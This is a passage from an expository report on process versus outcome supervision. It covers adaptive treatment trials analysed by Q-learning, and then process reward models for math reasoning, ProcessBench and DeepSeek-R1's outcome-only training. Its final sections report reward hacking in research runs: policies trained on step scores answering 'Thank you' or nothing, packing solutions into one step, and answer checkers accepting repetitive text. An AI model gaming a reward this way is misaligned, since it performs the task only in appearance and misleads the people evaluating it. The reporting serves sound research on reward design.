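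The advantage of starting with behavioral treatment also depends on the choice of final outcome. On a scale from 0 to 3, teachers' ratings of ADHD symptoms averaged 1.00 for children who started with behavioral treatment and 0.98 for those who started with medication. Parents' ratings were just as close. Classroom rules were a natural target for the report cards, so counting rule violations may have favored behavioral treatment. Starting with behavioral treatment and adjusting it led to fewer violations, but more children in that group needed and got a second treatment, so a low dose of behavioral treatment might not have had this effect alone. Cost may still favor starting with behavioral treatment, since *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions*, a later review, reports that the regimes that did so were cheaper over the school year.

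### Working backward from the last decision

The value of a first treatment depends on how well the doctor chooses the second. Backward induction deals with this by solving the last decision first. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in computer science in 1989, can do this with data from a trial. Let O₁ be what the doctor knows at the start, A₁ the first treatment, O₂ what the doctor has observed by the second decision, A₂ the second treatment, and Y the final outcome. O₂ can include early response, side effects or how closely the patient followed the treatment. For two decisions, the method has four steps:

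1. Fit Q₂. Use the patients who faced the second randomization to estimate Q₂(O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂) = E[Y | O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂].
2. Take the best second action. For each history, find the A₂ that gives the highest Q₂.
3. Carry that value back. Replace each of these patients' outcomes with V = max Q₂(O₁, A₁, O₂, a₂), where the maximum is over the possible second treatments a₂. Patients who simply continued their first treatment keep their actual Y.
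4. Fit Q₁. Estimate Q₁(O₁, A₁) = E[V | O₁, A₁], and choose the A₁ that gives the highest value.

The third step is needed because about half of the re-randomized patients received the worse second treatment by chance. Using their actual outcomes would underrate the first treatment, because a well-informed doctor would avoid following it with that second treatment.

In an invented example, patients start with treatment M or treatment B. M produces an early response in 60% of patients and B in 45%. Responders continue their treatment unchanged, and 50% of those on M eventually succeed, compared with 70% of those on B. Non-responders can have more of the same treatment or add the other one. Among non-responders to M, 30% succeed with more M and 20% with B added. Among non-responders to B, 40% succeed with more B and 60% with M added.

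The best second treatments are therefore more M after M, at 30%, and adding M after B, at 60%. Carrying these values back gives

M: 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 30% = 42%

B: 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 60% = 64.5%

M's early response rate is 15 percentage points higher than B's, but B's final success rate is 22.5 points higher than M's. Choosing by early response therefore has a surrogate regret of 22.5 points. Improving M's early response rate would not change the final ranking, because 50% of patients would succeed if everyone responded early to M, while 60% would succeed with B even if nobody responded early.

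The doctor can still use early response to identify which children need a second treatment. Final outcomes determine which treatment to start with and which second treatment to give.

B's 64.5% is the value of a whole regime, and it holds only if doctors make the right second choice. If a clinic always responded to failure by giving more of the same treatment, B would succeed in 31.5% + 0.55 × 40% = 53.5% of patients, which is still better than M, but by half as much.

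### Why a single regression misleads

Nahum-Shani and colleagues explain two ways in which a single regression of the final outcome on both treatments and the early response can lead to the wrong choice of first treatment.

The regression compares patients who had the same early response, so it leaves out any benefit the first treatment produces by improving that response. Suppose a treatment raises the early response rate from 40% to 60%, and that 80% of responders and 20% of non-responders succeed whichever treatment they had. The treatment then raises the success rate from 44% to 56%. But it makes no difference among patients with the same early response, so the regression gives it a coefficient of zero. Prentice's fourth criterion holds in this example. The better the early response is as a surrogate, the more of the treatment's effect the regression leaves out.

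The other problem arises when something unmeasured affects both the early response and the final outcome. Nahum-Shani and colleagues simulated a study of employees, in which A₁ is a moderate goal (−1) or a difficult one (+1), O₂ is how far the employee attained it, and Y is the annual performance assessment. U is a personality trait that nobody measured:

O₂ = 1 + 0.5U + 0.5A₁ + noise

Y = 1 + 0.5U + noise

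U and both noise terms have a variance of 1. Goal difficulty affects attainment but not the assessment. The researchers generated 1,000 samples of 500 employees and analyzed each sample both ways. The true effect of A₁ was zero, but the estimates from the single regression averaged −0.10. The estimates from Q-learning centered on zero. Both sets of estimates had a standard deviation of 0.06.

The bias follows from the equations. With A₁ held fixed, O₂ has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and a covariance with Y of 0.25, so its regression coefficient is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. But a difficult goal raises O₂ by 0.5 per unit of A₁ without improving Y, and the regression offsets this with a coefficient of −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 on A₁. If two employees have the same attainment and only one had the difficult goal that raises it, that employee probably has less of the helpful trait. A larger sample would make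 the wrong answer look more certain without removing the bias.

Q-learning includes O₂ in its second-stage regression, so the same −0.1 appears there. The first-stage regression leaves O₂ out, so the rise in O₂ counts in favor of the difficult goal. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which cancels the error.

Agent developers can easily make this mistake. If they compare two versions of an agent and control for the number of checkpoints each run had passed by the halfway point, they remove any improvement that came from the new version passing more checkpoints. They may also bias the comparison, because task difficulty affects both the early checkpoints and the final result.

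### What Q-learning found in the ADHD trial

Nahum-Shani and colleagues applied the method to the 138 children with complete data, 81 of whom had needed a second treatment. The final outcome was classroom performance after eight months, rated from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. They wanted to know whether the second treatment should depend on adherence, meaning how closely the family or school had followed the first one.

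When adherence to the first treatment had been low, adding the other treatment seemed to work better than increasing the first. The estimated advantage was about 1.5 points for children who had started with medication and 1.3 for those who had started with behavioral treatment. This makes sense, because a higher dose is unlikely to help a child who often misses the lower one. When adherence had been high, it was unclear from the data which option was better.

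The analysis then compared the first treatments, assuming that each would be followed by the best second-stage treatment. Among children who had not taken medication at school the year before, starting with behavioral treatment was better by about 0.34 points (90% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.68). Among children who had, the estimate favored starting with medication but was too uncertain to support a recommendation. The resulting regime starts with behavioral treatment for children without prior medication and with either treatment for the rest. If a child does poorly, the regime adds the other treatment when adherence has been low, and otherwise allows either adding the other treatment or intensifying the first.

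These findings are better treated as hypotheses. The researchers set the cut-offs for adherence after looking at the data, and chose different ones for the two treatments. Missing any planned day of medication counted as low adherence, whereas a child could miss up to a quarter of days of behavioral treatment. The article is also inconsistent about which second treatment is coded as +1 and which as −1, and swapping them would reverse the advice. Its written conclusions are clear, though, and a paper by Lei and colleagues, which shares two authors with it, reports the same finding.

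The results in Pelham and colleagues also seem to conflict with the advice to add the other treatment. Among children who did poorly on medication, those who got a higher dose did slightly better on almost every measure than those who had behavioral treatment added, although none of the differences reached the conventional 5% significance level. Both findings could be true, since Pelham and colleagues did not separate children by adherence and used a different main outcome. The 81 children were spread over two first treatments, two second treatments and two levels of adherence, which leaves only about ten in each combination.

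### Wrong models and misleading confidence intervals

Q-learning depends on its regression models being accurate. If the true relationship is curved but the model is a straight line, Q₂ will be wrong for some patients, and the third step will carry that error back into the choice of first treatment.

A related method, A-learning, needs fewer assumptions. Let H be the patient's history, and let A be 1 for a new treatment and 0 for the standard one. The expected outcome is then

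h(H) + A × C(H)

where h(H) is the expected outcome on the standard treatment and C(H) is the difference that the new treatment makes. Only C matters for the decision, because the doctor should give the new treatment whenever C(H) is positive. Q-learning has to model both h and C. A-learning, short for advantage learning, concentrates on C and makes use of the probability with which each patient receives each treatment. In a SMART the researchers set that probability themselves, so they know it exactly. In a large enough trial, the estimate of C will then be right even if the model of h is wrong.

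A-learning also carries back a different value, which is each patient's actual outcome plus whatever the better treatment would have added. If a child ended the year at 3.0 on the worse second treatment, and the better one adds 0.5 for children with that history, the value is 3.5. A child who got the better treatment keeps the actual score. Because these values start from real outcomes, mistakes in h matter less.

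Dai and Shete therefore describe A-learning as more robust than Q-learning to wrong models. But A-learning still needs a correct model of C, and Q-learning usually gives more precise estimates when all its models are correct.

Reliable confidence intervals for the first decision are hard to compute with either method. Suppose the second treatments are coded −1 and +1, and that Q₂ = m + cA₂ for patients with a particular history. The better treatment then gives m + |c|. If the two treatments are equally good, c is zero, but its estimate will be slightly above or below zero by chance, so the estimate of |c| will be positive. This makes the value carried back too high by 0.8 standard errors on average. Because |c| has a sharp corner at zero, standard confidence intervals for the first-stage effects may also be wrong, including those from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random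 resamples of the data.

The ADHD trial could plausibly have this problem. For children with high adherence, the estimates of c were 0.20 after medication and 0.30 after behavioral treatment, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.22, so the true values could well be zero. If they are, the values carried back for these children would be about 0.18 points too high. Most of this error cancels when comparing the first treatments, because it affects both. The remaining error slightly favors behavioral treatment, because more of the children who started with it went on to a second treatment. Even if all the children who went on had high adherence, the bias would be only about 0.04 points, which is small compared with the estimated difference of 0.34.

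Nahum-Shani and colleagues reduced the problem by setting c to zero whenever a test could not clearly distinguish it from zero. In simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues (2010), this correction produced intervals with the intended coverage. The trial needed the correction only once because it had two decisions. An agent's task can have hundreds, and if a developer works backward through all of them, each maximum is computed from values that may already be too high.

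These results also depend on randomization. If doctors had chosen the treatments, they might have given medication more often to children from families under strain, and Q-learning would have underestimated the medication's benefit unless the researchers had measured the strain and adjusted for it.

### Randomizing the definition of failure

Regimes like these need a threshold at which a patient counts as not responding, and researchers often have little evidence for where to set it. Lei and colleagues describe a trial for pregnant women with drug addiction in which a woman counted as not responding if she missed one day of treatment without an excuse. In a trial for nonverbal children with autism, a child had to improve by 25% on at least half of 14 language measures to count as a responder. A strict threshold helps struggling patients sooner, but it also changes the treatment of some who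 would have recovered without a change.

The ExTENd trial tested two thresholds for early non-response. Everyone in the trial was dependent on alcohol and started on naltrexone, a drug that dulls the pleasure of drinking. *A SMART Data Analysis Method for Constructing Adaptive Treatment Strategies* (Nahum-Shani, Ertefaie and colleagues, 2017) analyzed data from 250 participants. The first randomization assigned each person to a strict or lenient definition of non-response. Under the strict definition, a person became a non-responder after two heavy drinking days in the first eight weeks, and under the lenient one after five. A heavy drinking day meant at least four drinks for a woman or five for a man.

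Starting in week two, staff checked every week whether participants had met their assigned definition. As soon as someone did, staff randomized them again, to in-person counseling either with naltrexone or instead of it. Those who reached week eight without meeting the definition stayed on naltrexone, and a randomly chosen half of them also got regular telephone support. The final outcome was the share of days without alcohol over the full 24 weeks.

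The trial did not show which definition was better. After allowing for the best second treatments, the lenient definition led by about 2 percentage points in days without alcohol, with a 90% confidence interval from −4 to 6. Over 24 weeks, that is between about 7 fewer days without alcohol and 10 more. There was also no clear evidence that the choice should depend on how many years a person had been drinking. The researchers had chosen the trial's size to answer a different question, whether non-responders should stay on naltrexone during counseling.

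The best of the eight regimes built into the trial used the lenient definition. It replaced naltrexone with counseling for non-responders and added telephone support for all responders, and people following it went without alcohol on an estimated 78% of days. This is weak evidence for the lenient definition, because the highest of eight uncertain estimates is probably partly due to luck.

Researchers can also study the timing of the check. Dai and Shete propose moving patients to the next stage as soon as they reach a target instead of on a fixed date, which would spare them unnecessary weeks on drugs with side effects. In their simulations, this design cost less than a standard SMART and identified the best regime about as well.

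ExTENd's results were clearer for people who had responded. A third of them had still been drinking on more than 10% of days during the first stage, and telephone support helped this group. For someone who had been drinking on 20% of days, it raised the share of days without alcohol by about 6 percentage points, or 10 days over the 24 weeks. It had no clear benefit for responders who had drunk less. Nahum-Shani and colleagues therefore proposed a regime that guarantees telephone support only to the third who had been drinking more. They estimated that people following it would spend 77% of days without alcohol, almost the same as when every responder gets the calls. The pass/fail definition of response had grouped all responders together, although they needed different treatment.

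## Step-by-step labels in mathematical reasoning

Researchers studying mathematical reasoning avoid most of the waiting that slowed the medical trials. A computer can check a final answer instantly, and a model can write hundreds of solutions to one problem or restart from the middle of any of them. Two studies, one in 2022 and one in 2023, used these advantages to compare process supervision with outcome supervision and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

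### Right answers for the wrong reasons

DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of these two types of feedback. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems that a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the written solution.

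One model learned by imitating the worked solutions that come with the problems, which is a form of process supervision. Another saw only five worked examples and then trained on those of its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and its most common answer was graded. Final-answer error was similar, at 22.3% for the imitation model and 23.5% for the answer-trained model, but trace error was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second. The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap in trace error is uncertain.

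In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model trained on answers correctly found that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", an error that checking only the answer would not reveal.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of scorer. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict whether the final answer is right. The process reward model (PRM) learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions. Annotators marked the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

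The researchers then used each scorer to weight the vote among the imitation model's 96 solutions. Final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, or about nine problems out of 1,319. Trace error was also similar, at 4.4% and 3.5%. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, probably because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

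### PRM800K and best-of-N selection

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Human labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress toward the solution, and negative otherwise. These labels distinguish correctness from progress, but the researchers counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, so in practice the PRM mostly measured correctness.

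Labelers stopped at the first negative step, so step labels added to an outcome label only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect solution. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the latest PRM, which meant that the PRM had misjudged at least one step. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

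The researchers tested the scorers by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem, the scorer picks one, and only that solution's final answer counts. With N = 1,860, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote, while the PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with N = 100, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

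A majority vote fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one, but a good scorer can still pick the right one. On one trigonometry problem, only about two in 1,860 solutions were correct (0.1%), and the process reward model (PRM) picked a correct one.

The outcome reward model (ORM) and process reward model (PRM) had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the solutions. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Part of their advantage over models trained on answer checks arose because an answer check labels a solution as correct even when wrong reasoning led to the right answer.

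### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lightman and colleagues had step labels for almost 50 times as many solutions as Uesato and colleagues, who had so few that they started their PRM from the trained ORM. The two scorers in the earlier study therefore shared most of their training. Lightman and colleagues found that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is consistent with the earlier study's result.

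Step labels are also more valuable on harder problems. If 95% of solutions to a problem fail, learning that another one failed provides only 0.07 bits of information. A step label that shows which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake adds 3.3 bits.

The 22.3% and 23.5% results compare two ways of training the model that writes the solutions, while Lightman and colleagues kept that model fixed and compared only scorers. They also graded solutions by final answer alone, so some of the 78.2% they counted as correct may have contained wrong steps. Their study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding about trace error.

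OpenAI used the step-by-step labels only to train the scorer, and did not test whether a model trained on its scores would reason better. The company's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it credits the result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and claims a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better.

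### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N selection needs a single score for each solution. If each step's score is the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Another option is to take the minimum, which judges a solution by its weakest step. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

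| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

B scores higher with the product, and A with the minimum. The product also penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while twenty give 0.36. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, who got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a gap of three problems.

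### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, and a popular way to avoid them is Monte Carlo estimation. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. It labels a step by having a model continue from it N times and counting how many continuations, c, reach the known answer. The soft label is c/N, and the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The paper used hard labels with N = 8 to label about 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

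These labels estimate the Q-function of the model that writes the continuations, so a wrong step can score well if that model tends to correct the error. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils, and the solution begins "3 × 12 = 38". In five of eight continuations, the model corrects 38 to 36 and answers 31. In the other three, it answers 33. The wrong step gets a soft label of 5/8, or 0.625, and a hard label of 1.

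If all eight continuations from before the slip had succeeded, the step would have an estimated advantage of −0.375, which would show that it was a mistake. The label omits this comparison. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies the same overestimation in models that reflect on earlier steps and correct them, so better models may produce less accurate labels of correctness.

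Correct steps can also get wrong labels. If a problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed even after a correct step, all eight sampled continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step's hard label will be 0.

Sampling more continuations reduces this second error but makes the first one worse. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the step has a 59% chance of getting a hard label of 1 at N = 4 and an 83% chance at N = 8. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew.

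The labels were still useful for choosing solutions. A 70-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM picked a right answer for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K, but that comparison favored the automatic labels. There were four times as many of them, and they described solutions from models similar to the one being tested, while PRM800K described solutions from GPT-4.

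Scores from a model trained on Monte Carlo labels also need to be combined differently, because each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. If four steps each score 50%, the product is about 0.06, although the solution still has a 50% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that using the last step's score worked much better for these models than multiplying the scores.

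### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests directly whether a PRM can find errors, which best-of-N selection does not. It has 3,400 solutions written by 12 models, to problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. A scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is unclear whether to call a step correct when it follows validly from a wrong number.

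Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the answers. Three annotators reviewed each solution, with up to two more if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed, so the test may leave out the hardest cases.

The benchmark's F1 score combines a, the accuracy on solutions with an error, and b, the accuracy on fully correct ones:

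F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that approves everything has a = 0 and so an F1 of 0, even though b is 100%.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare labels from humans, a Monte Carlo method, and a model judge. The Monte Carlo method and the judge labeled the same solutions, so those two datasets differed only in their labels. The human labels came from PRM800K.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average F1, all four problem sets |
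|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels were best on the easy problems and by far the worst on the hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on them found the first mistake in only 12% of flawed solutions and wrongly reported a mistake in 46% of correct ones. Both failures are to be expected if lucky recoveries hide wrong steps and hard problems make correct steps look wrong. Human labels were best overall, although they covered only MATH problems and less than a third as many samples.

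To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data. A scorer trained on the remaining data was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels.

### Why best-of-N hides the difference

Best-of-8 selection ranks the three sources in the opposite order, although they are all within one percentage point. One reason is that it rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A scorer that rejects these solutions for their wrong steps may therefore get a lower best-of-8 result.

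Some PRMs also seem to score mainly the answer. For four publicly available PRMs, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Whether step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum, that score has the most influence on which solution is chosen.

The Qwen team tested two 72-billion-parameter scorers and found that its process reward model (PRM) was much better than its outcome reward model (ORM) at finding mistakes, but only slightly better at choosing answers. On ProcessBench, the PRM had an F1 of 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM reached 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%.

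A developer who uses best-of-N results to judge how well a PRM finds errors is relying on a surrogate. This surrogate can be tested like a medical one, with each scorer treated as one trial. Across the 12 scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested both ways, the correlation between best-of-N results and error-finding results is about 0.70. Without the Qwen team's two best PRMs, it falls to about 0.31. Best-of-N results can help identify an exceptionally good PRM, but they are a poor guide to which of several ordinary ones finds errors best.

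### ProcessBench in 2026

ProcessBench is still in regular use, for example in *SPRM* (2026) and *GPRM* (2026), two new methods for training PRMs. Scores have risen a long way. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, give these average F1 scores:

| Scorer | Training for the task | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None, prompted as a judge | 87.9 |
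| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Outcome labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted as a judge | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, prompted as a judge | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo labels and a model judge | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 |

An OpenAI model from 2024 has the top score, but the comparison includes only a few general models, so it doesn't show the best score now possible. The judges and TIPS can write out their reasoning before labeling the steps, which most older PRMs cannot do. That probably matters more than the type of label, since these models also differ in size and age.

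The TIPS result shows that a scorer can learn to find wrong steps from outcome labels alone, much as the ORM of Uesato and colleagues had begun to do. Other methods have been less successful. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a PRM trained only on outcomes averages 64.3. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds that automatically generated labels lead to very low scores and that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

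TIPS training barely improved best-of-8 selection. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 by 25 points, from 60.3, but the model picked a right answer only slightly more often, going from 72.8% to 73.3% of the time. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 78.1% of problems, so there was still room to improve.

### Choosing a solution and training on the score

Step labels have helped models choose among finished solutions, which is less demanding than serving as a training reward. Even so, a flawed reward model has more chances to pick a wrong solution that looks right when there are more candidates. On the easiest MATH problems, the outcome reward model (ORM) of Lightman and colleagues became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates grew, while their process reward model (PRM) did not. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more candidates when they used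 7-billion-parameter reward models but rose with 70-billion-parameter ones.

Training demands more of the scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training directly on PRM scores can lead to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues improved a model by training it on step scores, but their PRM then became less useful for choosing among the model's solutions. Before the training, the PRM picked a right answer for 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterward, the PRM reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

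## DeepSeek-R1 and training on final answers alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was taught to reason by rewarding correct final answers, without a process reward model (PRM). The paper is the best-known case for outcome supervision.

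### From 15.6% to 77.9%

The cleanest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a preliminary model. The team started from a base model trained only to predict text and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. A math answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, a computer ran the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning in the required format, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

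Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had labeled rechecking as a good step, so it presumably spread because attempts that included it were more often right.

The reasoning was also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, which a reward for correct answers does not discourage. The team first trained the released model to imitate a few thousand readable solutions, and later added a reward for using one language. That model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

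The results of this training depend heavily on the starting model. When the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model the same way, it reached only 47.0% on AIME. Another model of that size reached 72.6% by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning. At this size, training on complete solutions worked better than training a model on whether its own answers were correct.

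### GRPO with four attempts

DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek's version divides each attempt's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. With a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token of the attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

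In an invented group of four attempts at the pencil problem, two reach the right answer, 3 × 12 − 5 = 31. The mean and standard deviation of the four rewards are both 0.5.

| Attempt | First step | Second step | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 5 = 31 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 5 = 29 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 × 12 = 38 | 38 − 5 = 31 | 1 | +1 |

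Training reinforces the correct multiplication, 36, in attempt 1 but penalizes it in attempt 2. It reinforces the wrong one, 38, in attempt 4 and never penalizes it. This group alone therefore shifts the model toward 38. Over many groups, training will favor 36 because it will lead to the right answer more often.

If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its tokens would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58, so rare successes get more weight. If all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The initial 15.6% is therefore important. On a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time, compared with 1.6% of the time at a success rate of 0.1%.

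GRPO's main attraction is that it doesn't require training a second model. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains one of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial response. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later correct what it has written. Their objection applies equally to a PRM that predicts success. But PPO came close to GRPO in their own comparison once they had tuned it carefully, so the objection isn't decisive.

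### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding learned reward models, whether the models score outcomes or steps. These models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The hacking they document involved a model that scored helpfulness, not a PRM. Its scores kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems, so the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

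Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains an error that a PRM scores highly. Best-of-8 selection will encounter such a solution in fewer than one problem in 1,000. But training makes the error more likely each time it is rewarded, so the policy can end up making it routinely.

Selection and training also combine step scores differently. Selection often uses the lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show that using the sum can harm training even when the PRM selects well. Their PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, picked a right answer from 1,024 solutions for 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on the sum of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at training step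 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

One of their training examples shows why. The first three of its nine steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. The last row applies the strict form of the minimum rule that Cheng and colleagues propose.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
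| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit by sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, planning gets large positive credit and all the solving gets negative credit, so the policy learned to plan and never solve. With the minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. Planning is therefore no longer rewarded if the solution that follows is bad.

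Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains with a smoothed version of the minimum. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the model averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, against 48.3% for training on final answers. PURE also needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. A mixture that used PRM scores throughout and added final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems did best, at 53.3%. Nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems, and on the other four benchmarks the three methods are within a point of each other. But the mixture also led by 2 to 4 points on average with two other starting models, so some of the benefit is probably real.

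Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, PRM scores kept climbing while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the policy had begun to answer with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step without information about what follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. In another variant, which compared steps in a way that penalized longer solutions, the policy learned to put everything into one step, so the PRM had no separate steps to score.

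Checking final answers can also fail. In a run that combined both rewards and doubled the weight of the PRM reward, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Potential-based shaping

The polite replies raise the more general question of what kind of step bonus a developer can add without changing which behavior is best. Reinforcement learning researchers faced this question long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles because each loop earned the bonus for approaching the goal and riding away carried no penalty.

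Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the bonuses that avoid this. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. For a step from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count γ times as much. Over three steps, from s₁ to s₄, the discounted bonuses add up to

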